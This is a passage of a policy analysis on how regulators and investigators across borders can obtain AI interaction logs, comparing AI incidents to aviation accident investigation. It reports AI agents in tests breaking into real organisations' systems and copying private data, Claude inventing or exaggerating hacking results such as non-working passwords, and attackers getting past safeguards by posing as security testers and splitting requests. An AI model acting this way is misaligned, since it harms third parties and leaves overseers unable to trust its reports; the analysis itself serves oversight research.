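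Article 2(8) also has an exception for testing "in real world conditions", but it is probably a weak basis for the Commission's case. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. The agents did reach real systems, but OpenAI and Anthropic had planned simulations that went wrong.

The Commission would have a stronger case for asking about models that the companies later released. Anthropic describes the models in its incidents as production models, except for the internal research model and an early version of Opus 4.6. Even if the Act did not regulate the tests, the AI Office could ask for the transcripts to check whether Anthropic had properly assessed the risks of models it now offers to customers. Anthropic concedes that its checks before release did not lead it to expect misalignment this severe.

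The same approach would be harder to apply to OpenAI's internal model, which the company has quarantined. The AI Office might have to start from GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents copied some of Hugging Face's private data, or from any released model that shares the internal model's training.

If the broad reading of the exemption prevails, the AI Office will have no clear right to the logs of a model that a company uses only internally, however capable the model is. Other laws would still apply. A European organisation that an agent had broken into could go to the police, who could seek the transcripts through mutual legal assistance. But computer crime normally requires intent, and it would be hard to show that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic intended these attacks.

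### Trade secrets, security, jurisdiction and privacy

Privacy is a minor obstacle to sharing these logs. An agent may have collected personal data, such as rows from a customer database or the name of a software maintainer, but the company can usually remove it without damaging the evidence. EU transfer rules don't restrict data entering the EU.

Security is a strong reason not to publish everything, since a transcript may contain working passwords and describe flaws that the victim has not fixed. It is a weaker reason to withhold a transcript from a regulator that must keep it confidential, particularly once the victim has changed its passwords. Still, a large collection of transcripts of successful attacks would make the AI Office an attractive target for hackers.

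Trade secrets also deserve some protection, because a competitor could use an unreleased model's reasoning to help imitate the model. But Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and to let Anthropic employees share confidential information, so a developer can evidently manage this risk when it chooses who reads the logs. Article 78 gives developers legal protection when they don't choose the reader.

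Jurisdiction is the most serious of the four. The AI Office is the only body with the power to compel answers that is known to have asked about these incidents, and the research exemption may remove that power. The organisations the agents attacked have to rely on the developers' goodwill or go to court.

They also have to know there is something to ask for. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed the attack, and Anthropic overlooked its own January incident for about seven months. A regulator would have the same difficulty even with unrestricted access. Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and they could not read millions of transcripts. They would mostly have to rely on the company to find the relevant ones, so they should ask how it searched as well as what it found.

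## Voluntary sharing by AI companies and safety institutes

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered from its own logs that hackers were using its models to break into other organisations. No regulator had asked for those logs, and the company decided whom to tell and how much to share. Voluntary sharing needs no treaty or production order, but the company chooses what to disclose.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

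Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a group the company believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work. The hackers had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

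Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September, within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, described the detection in testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). The company uses classifiers to detect cyber misuse, along with pattern-matching rules like those security firms use to recognise malicious software. One of these systems raised an alert, and staff then investigated for ten days. The hackers had split the work across many accounts and into small requests that often looked harmless, so no single account's log would have shown the whole attack.

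The times in the logs helped Anthropic identify the group. The hackers kept Chinese office hours, including lunch breaks, and observed Chinese holidays. Anthropic also relied on evidence about their network and their choice of targets, but it has withheld some of that evidence. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington responded that tracing cyberattacks is complex and accused the United States of smearing China. Outsiders can't settle that dispute from what Anthropic has published.

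The logs were less reliable as evidence of which break-ins had succeeded. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work. A transcript in which the model claims to have entered a database is therefore weak evidence until someone compares it with the database owner's records. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions but has not said how much the victims helped to confirm them.

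During the ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It has not said which authorities, or in which countries. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reported that as many as four intrusions had succeeded. None was against the US government, but the company would not say whether the hackers had tried to breach it. Graham wrote in his testimony that the targets included foreign governments. It is unclear whether those governments heard from Anthropic, from the US government, or not at all.

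Members of Congress had some trouble finding out what the US government knew. Senators Hassan and Ernst (2025) wrote to the National Cyber Director about the campaign on 2 December, urging continued coordination with Congress. At the House hearing two weeks later, Representative Dale Strong asked how much the Department of Homeland Security can see when hackers misuse AI tools, and Graham did not know. Another member wanted to thank whichever part of the department had worked with Anthropic, and Graham offered to follow up. Graham runs a research team and may not deal with the department, so his answers don't show that the department received no information.

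### The complaint about missing detail

Anthropic published its 13-page report on 13 November, about two months after it detected the campaign. The report describes each phase of the attack but contains no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as network addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files, that let other organisations search their own systems for the same intruder.

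CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, on Anthropic's report about the campaign: "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report." Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, explained in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without indicators, an organisation can't tell whether it was a victim too. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted prompts, code samples and examples of where the model had failed, which amounts to asking for parts of the interaction log.

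Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. It did not want to give them to the general public. Graham later told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI developers.

Klein's answer is reasonable for the prompts, because a prompt that got past Claude's safeguards could help the next attacker, but it is less convincing for the indicators. As Murray points out, American and foreign cyber agencies had recently published detailed indicators from another Chinese state campaign. Publishing indicators warns the hackers to change their equipment, but the agencies evidently thought the benefit to defenders was worth it. A company in Lyon with no agreement with Anthropic got only the general description, unless Anthropic had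 already identified it as a target.

### What companies usually pass on

AI companies usually share identifiers, technical indicators and summaries. An email address or payment detail lets another company check whether a banned user also has an account there. A network address lets a possible victim search its own records for it. A summary describes what the user was trying to do.

AI companies seldom share whole conversations. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 by writing a summary of each account's activity and drawing its findings from the summaries. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies from about eight more months of investigations and says that the company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Even a legislator's request for more can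 fail. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, complained that Anthropic had not released the logs he asked for after that summer's agent break-ins.

There are good reasons for this caution. The espionage logs would have contained passwords and database records that Claude had stolen, so every extra copy would have put the victims at more risk. Short extracts are also legally easier to share, since the Stored Communications Act (SCA), if it covers chatbots, restricts disclosure of message content more than disclosure of account data. Even an identifier can be personal data, so a European office would need one of the GDPR's grounds for sending it abroad.

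But a summary can contain mistakes. Anthropic's first account of the 2026 break-ins claimed too much about what its models had believed, and someone with only that account would have had no way to notice. A summary is often enough to block a known attacker, but an investigator who wants to know why a model cooperated needs the exchange itself.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The sharing so far takes place among six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that the agreement covers:

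- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) or poisoned training data.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share details of possible attackers and technical indicators.
- Capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help make biological weapons, attack computer systems or act autonomously.

The hackers' campaign would fit the second category because they manipulated Claude. Whether the Lyon case fits depends on what went wrong. If hidden text in an email hijacked the accounting firm's agent, the AI company could tell the other members about the vulnerability. If the agent simply misread its task and sent the files to the wrong person, the agreement might not cover the incident, even though other companies' agents may make the same mistake.

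The Frontier Model Forum also limits how recipients may use the information. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including threat detection, safety research, model evaluations and incident planning. All nine are for safety and security, a restriction meant to protect members' intellectual property and keep competitors from using the arrangement to coordinate their business. None mentions giving evidence to police or a regulator.

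Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols in the first year of sharing. The Forum says these exchanges led to concrete improvements in its members' security, but it has not published how many there were or an example that outsiders could check. In May 2026 it planned to bring in other AI companies and was still exploring how to share information with governments. All six participants belong to American corporate groups, so an attacker they have all banned could move to a French or Chinese developer that does not know about him.

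The Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory incident reports, arguing that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to reporting duties or penalties. The concern is real, because a company that tells its competitors about a break-in creates a record of when it knew, and the reporting deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice run from that moment. This justifies protecting what companies volunteer, but it doesn't justify letting them decide whether to report serious incidents. The logs a regulator needs most may be ones that show a company's own negligence, which the company has little reason to volunteer.

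### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" with each other and with the federal government, despite other laws that might forbid it. The definition covers information needed to describe or identify an attack, including its method and the weakness it exploits. A prompt that tells an agent to attack a server could well qualify, and the AI company could then share it even if the Stored Communications Act (SCA) would otherwise protect it.

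The Act protects companies that follow its rules from lawsuits for sharing information. Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) also describes protections against antitrust claims, freedom-of-information requests and some regulatory uses of the information. Giving an indicator to the government also doesn't waive legal privilege, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains.

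In return, the company must check each indicator before sharing it and remove any information not directly related to the threat that it knows to be personal information about a specific person, or use software that does this. The hacker's network address can stay, but the name of a customer in a stolen database would normally have to be removed. A list of addresses is easy to check, but a transcript of thousands of requests takes much more work, which is another reason why companies send extracts.

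The Act doesn't authorise sharing with foreign governments, because its definitions of permitted recipients exclude foreign powers. Anthropic could use it to send an indicator to OpenAI or the FBI, and probably to a private security firm in France, but not to the French police or Britain's AI Security Institute. The Act also can't protect a company from liability under another country's law. It applies only to threats to computer systems, so it would not have covered a warning about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats.

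Congress has repeatedly let the Act come close to expiring. The Act lapsed on 30 September 2025, within days of the end of Anthropic's ten-day inquiry, and a company that shared indicators that October could not be sure the Act protected it. Congress revived the Act in November, at first until the end of January. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) records that Congress then extended it to 30 September 2026.

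Another temporary extension keeps the protections in force until 11 December 2026. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035. A long renewal is stalled in the Senate because Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that it include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). If the Act lapses again, sharing will still be legal in many cases, but company lawyers will have to work out which ones.

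### Joint tests by the safety institutes

Government AI safety institutes work mostly with test transcripts, which they can share more freely. In November 2024 several of them formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

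The network had run three joint tests by the summer of 2025. The first was a pilot in which American, British and Singaporean experts assessed Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages.

In early 2025, Singapore's institute led a test of two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts about subjects such as crime, privacy and attempts to get past safeguards. An AI model judged the answers, and people also reviewed them. Both the safeguards and the AI judge were less reliable in some languages than in others. A British institute that received only the judge's scores for Telugu might therefore draw the wrong conclusion about a model. It would also need the answers and someone who could read them.

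The third test, in July 2025, was about agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The participants used tasks from public benchmarks and both open and closed models. They mainly wanted to learn how to test agents consistently, and the models' scores were secondary. This was sensible, because two institutes can get different scores from the same model if one gives it more attempts or a broken tool. The institutes would have to compare the transcripts step by step to find out why.

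Such exercises are useful practice for an incident, since institutes that record agents' actions in compatible ways can read each other's logs more easily. But the testers wrote or chose the tasks themselves, and the tests required no user conversations or company records of real accidents. The network does not appear to have published general rules on who may keep another member's transcripts or pass them on. The papers on the second and third tests also do not list the United States among the participants, although its institute has some of the closest contacts with the American developers.

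### What the British and American institutes may see

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute get access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. In a disclosure form for the House hearing, Graham (2025) listed an Anthropic agreement with each institute. Both agreements cover testing before release, and neither involves payment. The American institute's first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, from August 2024, also covered access after release.

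The institutes can see much more than an ordinary customer can. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had let them test versions of its models with different levels of protection and had given them its safety classifiers' scores. OpenAI said it had given the British institute prototypes of its safeguards and the written reasoning of its internal safety monitor. With this access, an institute can see whether a classifier missed a dangerous request or flagged it but failed to stop it.

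These arrangements produce test transcripts, and nothing public suggests they give either institute a general right to read customers' conversations. An institute that wanted the log of a real incident would have to ask the developer for it separately. Sometimes the institute itself has the log, as the British one did after its own tests went wrong in July 2026.

The detailed terms do not appear to be public, so it is harder to establish whether the institutes may pass what they see to other governments. The British and American institutes can clearly share some of it with each other. They agreed in April 2024 to work together, and besides o1 they jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. There is no sign of a general permission to give confidential material to others, such as Japan or the EU's AI Office.

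An institute would be wise to ask the developer first in any case, because a developer that felt betrayed could refuse it access to the next model. The developer might well agree, since Graham told Congress that testing had been one of the most helpful areas of cooperation with American allies. But asking first in effect gives the developer a veto over which governments learn of a problem. If the British institute found something alarming in an American model, it could probably warn Japan in general terms, but the Japanese institute might have to negotiate with the developer for the transcript.

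### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment. The evaluation group METR reviewed that claim and published its conclusions on 20 October 2026. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report.

Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

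The extra material therefore changed the reasons for the judgment more than the judgment itself. The reasons still matter because the models are improving quickly. If good monitoring keeps the risk low, it may stay low in the next model, but we can't assume that if the risk is low only because the current model has limited ability. A foreign regulator who had read only the public report could have agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but misjudged how long it would hold.

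Anthropic gave METR this access voluntarily, and readers have to trust METR's account of examples they can't see. That trust seems fairly well placed, since METR published criticism that Anthropic probably didn't welcome. But METR can't compel Anthropic to share anything, and Anthropic could choose a more agreeable reviewer next time. If the AI Act applies, the AI Office doesn't depend on Anthropic's consent. It could request the same examples under Article 91, and it knows from METR's review that they exist.

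## Aviation accident investigation as a model

When an airliner crashes outside the country that built it, the Chicago Convention of 1944 already determines which country investigates and which others may take part. The country that built the airliner therefore doesn't have to rely on others to volunteer evidence. Ezell and colleagues drew on aviation methods for their framework, and other researchers have proposed an AI investigation body modeled on aviation's. The treaty works well when the country holding the evidence wants to cooperate, but gives other countries little help when that country doesn't.

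### Which country investigates, and who may join

Under Article 26 of the Chicago Convention, the country where a foreign aircraft has a serious accident must hold an inquiry, let the country that registered the aircraft send observers, and give that country the report. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets out the detailed procedure in *Annex 13* (2024), which it first adopted in 1951. A country can depart from the annex if it notifies ICAO, but it must still follow Article 26.

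The country where the accident happened, called the state of occurrence, protects the wreckage and quickly notifies the states of registry, operator, design and manufacture. It leads the investigation unless it delegates the job. If the accident happened over the high seas, the state of registry leads.

If the state of occurrence does nothing, the others can ask it in writing to hand over the investigation. If it doesn't reply within 30 days, the state that asked should begin its own investigation "with such information as is available". According to a note in the annex, this doesn't necessarily give that state access to the crash site, the wreckage or any other evidence in the state of occurrence.

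Each of the four notified states may appoint an accredited representative, who can bring advisers, often from the airline or the manufacturer. The representative may examine the wreckage, see all relevant evidence, be present when investigators read the recorders, and comment on the findings. In return, the representative must share what their own state knows and may not publish anything about the investigation without the lead state's consent. A state involved only because its citizens died has much less access. It may send an expert to visit the site and see the facts the lead state has approved for release, and it receives the final report.

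The lead investigator has a right to "unhampered access" to the recorders and must have them read without delay. If the lead state has no suitable laboratory, the annex recommends using another country's, chosen for its abilities, speed and location. If police want the same recorder as evidence, a court official can carry it to the laboratory, so that the court keeps custody while the investigators get the data.

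A preliminary report is due within 30 days. According to ICAO's *Fact Sheet Accident Investigation*, the lead state may keep that report confidential, though the 2024 edition of the annex recommends publishing one for accidents that attract great public attention. The participating states later comment on a draft of the final report and can have any comments the lead state rejects attached to it. The lead state should publish the final report within 12 months if possible. Otherwise, it must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident.

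### Why the sole aim is prevention

Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Pilots and mechanics have good reason to say little if they expect prosecutors to see their statements. Accidents also tend to have several causes, and an investigator looking for someone to blame may stop after finding the first.

This doesn't give anyone immunity. Prosecutors and courts can run their own proceedings, but the safety investigation must stay separate from them. If investigators suspect sabotage or another unlawful act, they must make sure the aviation security authorities are told at once.

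The annex protects some records, including cockpit voice recordings, witness statements and private information about the people involved, from other uses. The lead state may release them for another purpose only if its designated authority applies a balancing test and finds that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations.

Suppose a prosecutor wants a cockpit recording to prove that a captain ignored an alarm. Appendix 2 of the annex requires the authority to first ask whether the court could establish that fact without the recording. If the flight data show when the alarm sounded and what the captain did with the controls, the authority denies the request. If only the recording can establish the fact, the authority weighs factors such as the crew's privacy, the safeguards against further disclosure, and any sign of gross negligence or criminal intent. Even if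 the authority grants the request, the state must still keep the audio from the public. According to ICAO training slides, cockpit recordings are protected from the moment the accident occurs, and the protection continues after the final report.

Many countries had not written this into their own law. Slides published by SKYbrary (2020), an aviation safety library, put worldwide implementation of laws against disclosing cockpit recordings at about 49%. The annex's list of protected records is also dated. IFALPA's *Protection of All Cockpit Recordings*, from the international pilots' federation, criticizes the list for not clearly covering phone video taken in the cockpit.

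The list covers cockpit voice recordings and investigators' analysis of flight data, but not the raw flight data, so it treats what people said differently from what the machine did. An AI version could similarly give strong protection to users' words and less to an agent's tool calls and error messages. This distinction would be harder to maintain, because a tool call often contains the user's words. If an agent searches a mailbox for "divorce lawyer", for example, the record of that search looks like technical data but contains private information.

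### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which had just taken off from Tehran. All 176 people on board died. Iran denied responsibility for three days and then admitted it.

Iran was the state of occurrence, so Article 26 put it in charge of investigating an act by its own armed forces. Ukraine took part as the state of registry and operator, and the United States as the state of design and manufacture. Many of the dead were Canadian citizens or residents, but the treaty entitled Canada only to the limited access of a country with victims.

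Iran had both recorders, and on the day of the crash the head of its civil aviation authority said it would not give them to Boeing or the Americans. Iran didn't have to hand them over, because the annex gave the US a right to take part in reading them but not to do the reading itself. The recorders were damaged and Iran lacked the equipment to read them. It asked French and American investigators for that equipment and complained that it had received no positive answer. In mid-January an Iranian official said the recorders would go to Ukraine, but backed away from this a day later.

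In March Iran told ICAO that it was willing to send the recorders abroad. The pandemic then delayed the trip, and Iran made a formal request to the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, in June. The BEA began work in Paris on 20 July, more than six months after the crash, with investigators present from several of the other countries. Within a few days it had the data from both recorders, including 19 seconds of cockpit recording from after the first explosion.

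The other countries could offer laboratories, complain at ICAO and press Iran in public, but they could not force it to send the recorders anywhere or meet a deadline. "Without delay" is a binding standard, but nobody can fine a country that ignores it or seize the recorders. The Convention's procedure for disputes between states is far too slow to preserve evidence.

The recorders also couldn't show why the unit had fired. In its final report, in March 2021, Iran blamed a misaligned air defence system and an operator who mistook the airliner for a threat. Ukraine and Canada found the report badly inadequate. A Canadian forensic team had no access to Iranian witnesses or military records. It found no evidence of a premeditated attack, but blamed the recklessness of Iran's civil and military authorities.

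Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain took Iran to the International Court of Justice under a different treaty in 2023 and brought a separate case before ICAO's governing council in January 2024. In March 2025, five years after the crash, the council rejected Iran's objection that the council had no jurisdiction, and Iran appealed that decision to the Court.

During the six-month delay, one government physically held the evidence, distrusted the country most able to read it, and had a strong reason to fear the result. Privacy law and data localization played no visible part in the delay.

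### Flight 171

Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787 bound for London, crashed seconds after leaving Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025 and killed 260 people. India was the state of occurrence, registry and operator, and the United States was the state of design and manufacture. On 25 June, India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) downloaded the data from one of the two recorders at its own laboratory in Delhi, using equipment that American investigators had supplied. The download came 13 days after the crash, compared with more than six months for Flight 752.

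The AAIB released its preliminary report on 12 July 2025, a month after the crash. It found that both engines' fuel switches had moved to the "cutoff" position seconds after take-off. It also paraphrased an exchange in which one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he hadn't, but it did not identify the speakers. This was probably the worst amount to disclose, because it set off worldwide speculation about the captain that no one outside the investigation could check.

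Evidence continued to cross borders in the second year. According to IANS's *Air India Crash* (2026), the Indian government told parliament in July 2026 that investigators had found nothing wrong with the fuel switches' locking mechanism. The whole thrust control module, which contains the switches, was at the manufacturer's site in Seattle for examination.

The captain's father and an Indian safety organisation have asked India's Supreme Court for an independent, court-supervised inquiry. They argue that nobody can trust the investigation without independent access to the cockpit recording. The AAIB replied that the law contains an "absolute statutory prohibition" on giving the recording to the public or any external committee. It also argued that its investigation was international, under the Chicago Convention, rather than purely domestic, according to The Pioneer's *Draft final probe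 report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026).

The AAIB's position on public access is well supported. Its position on access by an external committee seems stricter than Annex 13, which allows a designated authority to release a recording after the balancing test. The petitioners' complaint is still serious, because the rule that protects the pilots' privacy also prevents a dead pilot's father from checking investigators' conclusions about his son.

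Others say the AAIB is withholding more than voice recordings. In September 2026, the Foundation for Aviation Safety, an American group, accused it of withholding maintenance records and flight data. Gajara (2026) reported in *US Aviation Safety Group Accuses AAIB Of Withholding Critical Data* that the AAIB said its team was examining documents the group had sent through a British expert.

The final report was due in June 2026, if possible. Shortly before the anniversary of the crash, Chitra reported in *Air India 171 Crash Final Report Unlikely By June 12* that British, American and European investigators had not received a draft. The AAIB then promised a draft for October. On 18 November the government told the Supreme Court that the investigation was nearly over and asked for two to three more weeks to follow international protocols. Mohanty (2026) reported in *Ahmedabad Air India crash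 probe in final stages* that the final report was still not public.

### How many investigations produce a report

The Flight 171 investigation is not unusually late. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2023), examined 214 accident investigations from 2018 to 2022 and found that only 96 met the Convention's requirements. Just 31 produced a report in less than a year.

Later counts are somewhat better. IFALPA's *Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026) cites IATA's figure that reports had been completed for 63% of 203 accidents between 2019 and 2023. BusinessDay's *Most African countries delay, withhold air accident reports* puts the share for African countries at only 19%. Lampert's *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say* (2026) reports that in November 2026 IATA's safety director, Mark Searle, still put the share of published reports at about half and saw no real progress.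 The counts cover different years and may define a finished report differently, so part of the apparent improvement could be due to these differences.

These countries have a binding treaty, decades of practice and, usually, a recorder in the wreckage. A new system for AI would have none of those advantages and would be unlikely to do better in its first years. But people can still learn from an accident that has no final report, because the manufacturer's country normally sees the evidence long before a report would be published. That early access may be the most valuable thing for AI regulators to copy.

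### Applying the roles to AI

The table sets the roles in the Flight 171 investigation beside those in the Lyon case.

| Role | Flight 171 | The Lyon case | Where the comparison breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of occurrence: where the accident happened | India | France, probably | The clients, the stranger and the server may be in other countries, and one faulty model can cause harm in many places at once |
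| State of registry: where the aircraft is registered | India | None | No register gives a model or an agent a nationality |
| State of the operator: where the airline is based | India | France, where the accounting firm is | The firm may have no technical knowledge of the agent and only part of the log |
| State of design: home of the company responsible for the design | United States | United States, home of the model's developer | Others can modify an open-weight model, and a developer can change its own model without a new certificate |
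| State of manufacture: home of the company that did the final assembly | United States | Home of the company that combined the model with its tools and instructions | Several companies may have contributed, and the firm may have done some of the assembly itself |
| Holder of the recorder | India, which recovered it from the crash site | The developer in California, or a company that hosts the model | The holder may be responsible for the accident, and the log may expire within 30 days |

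The missing register matters because Annex 13 uses it to decide which country investigates when an accident has no clear location, so AI would need another rule. The operator's home country is a fairly good candidate, since it can usually question the people who set the agent its task. In the Lyon case, France would lead the investigation even if the client files ended up in Brazil. The rule works less well for a consumer chatbot, where the "operator" might be either the user or the company running the service.

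Aviation has just begun to deal with a related problem. Since 26 November 2026, Annex 13 has covered certain remotely piloted aircraft, and investigators must now also be able to examine the remote pilot's station, the data link and the associated recordings. The station could be in a different country from the wreckage, much as an AI agent can act in France while its model runs in Ireland.

AI logs also contain many more people's words. A cockpit recording captures a small crew who know they are being recorded, but the log of an agent that reads a firm's email could include hundreds of clients who have never heard of the agent. Annex 13 protects private information about persons "involved in the accident", and it isn't clear that a client whose tax letter the agent opened would count. An AI treaty would therefore have to protect such bystanders explicitly.

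The most serious difference is who holds the recorder. An airliner's recorder is on board when it crashes, so the country where the accident happens usually starts with the best evidence. An AI log stays with the company that ran the model. The French investigator therefore starts in roughly Canada's position in January 2020, while the United States, which can compel the developer, is in Iran's. The United States is much more likely to cooperate than Iran was, and many of its companies want to sell in France. But a treaty that copied Annex 13's roles without giving the harmed country a right to the log would leave the investigator dependent on that cooperation.

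### Proposals for an AI investigation body

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in the journal *PNAS*, modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes. He wanted independent experts to review important systems before use, monitor them and investigate their failures. A year later, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* that every robot should have the equivalent of a flight recorder, to record what the robot sensed and how it decided to act.

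Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, added a way for such a body to learn of incidents. Their *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) recommended combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports with an independent agency to investigate important incidents. All these proposals mainly cover what a body should do within one country, so they don't solve the French investigator's problem unless other countries' investigators can take part.

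The United States has tried a similar model for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022, brought together officials and industry experts to study major incidents, but it could not compel anyone to provide evidence. Its best-known report, from 2024, examined how Chinese hackers had read US officials' email on Microsoft's systems, and concluded that the intrusion was preventable. The board severely criticised Microsoft, which had cooperated with the review. The State Department had discovered the intrusion through detailed logs that it paid extra for, and Microsoft later made those logs free for more customers.

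A board without legal powers can produce a tough and useful report, but it is easy to abolish. In January 2025 the new US administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. An AI board would need to be established by law, and probably by treaty, to survive a change of government.

### Objections

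Airlines have a few dozen accidents a year, while chatbots give harmful or false answers every day. An AI investigation board would therefore have good reason to set a high threshold for cases, but the number of incidents is a weak objection to having a board. A board that took only deaths, major break-ins and similarly serious near misses might have had five or six cases in 2026, including the Tumbler Ridge shooting and the summer's agent attacks.

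Getting the findings acted on is a harder problem. The NTSB can't order an airline to do anything. Its recommendations have force because the Federal Aviation Administration can turn them into binding rules and ground an aircraft type. The United States has no equivalent of an aircraft type certificate for AI models, so an American AI investigation board would mostly be advising the companies it had criticised. In the EU, the AI Office could turn a recommendation into an order if the AI Act covers the conduct.

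Victims may object to the ban on assigning blame. If an AI treaty gave chat logs the same protection as cockpit recordings, Judge Corley could probably not have ordered the publication of the Tumbler Ridge logs, and the families might have had to pass a balancing test before using them in court. OpenAI would have gained a good deal from that secrecy. Cockpit recordings deserve protection partly because pilots must speak freely to fly safely, a reason that doesn't apply to a company's decision not to report a dangerous user. An AI investigation body could reasonably protect users' private words and what employees tell its investigators, while letting victims obtain the company's existing records through the courts.

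The investigators would also have to be separate from the regulator. Under the AI Act, companies report incidents to an office that can fine them, so that office can't credibly promise their engineers that it only wants to learn. Aviation has mostly solved this by keeping investigation and regulation in separate institutions. A separate AI body would need its own lawful way to exchange personal data with foreign counterparts. The financial supervisors' arrangement is a possible template.

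Time may be the worst problem, because in the year that Annex 13 allows for a final report, a developer may release several new models and withdraw the one that failed. Even a perfect report could then be about a system that nobody uses any more. Some findings would still apply, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments failed in ways that have little to do with a particular model. For the rest, the preliminary report would matter more than the final one. To produce it within 30 days, investigators would need an order preserving the log and the model version on the day they learned of the incident.

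## Ways to examine logs without handing over whole conversations

An investigator can often learn enough from part of a conversation, or from a count across many conversations, without copying everything a user wrote. These methods work only if the log still exists, so the first step is to prevent its deletion.

### Preserving the log

A preservation request moves no data out of the company, so it can go out on the day of the incident. In the Lyon case, it should name the firm's account, the dates, the tool calls, the system prompt, any classifier scores and the exact model version.

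The investigator learns nothing at the preservation stage. A preservation request fails if the log has already expired or the firm had zero data retention. It can also be too broad, like the New York order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats from users around the world. Limiting the request to one account, or to conversations that used one faulty tool, avoids most of that problem.

### Redaction and pseudonyms

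Redaction software finds and removes names, addresses and account numbers. Pseudonymization instead replaces them with consistent labels, so that one client becomes "Person 4" throughout the log and an investigator can still follow what the agent did with Person 4's file. The investigator also still sees the order of events, the tool calls and most of the model's written reasoning.

Both methods can remove the decisive clue. Suppose the stranger's email address differs from a client's by one letter. After redaction, the log shows only that the agent wrote to "Email 2" instead of "Email 1", and the investigator can't see why it confused the two. The company could answer a follow-up question about the addresses, but only if the investigator thought to ask.

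Removing names also protects users less than one might expect. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested this on real chats without names or other obvious identifiers. They acted as an AI company that has a person's earlier conversations on file and receives new ones anonymously. Software turned each conversation into numbers representing its meaning, then looked for the earlier conversation closest to each new one.

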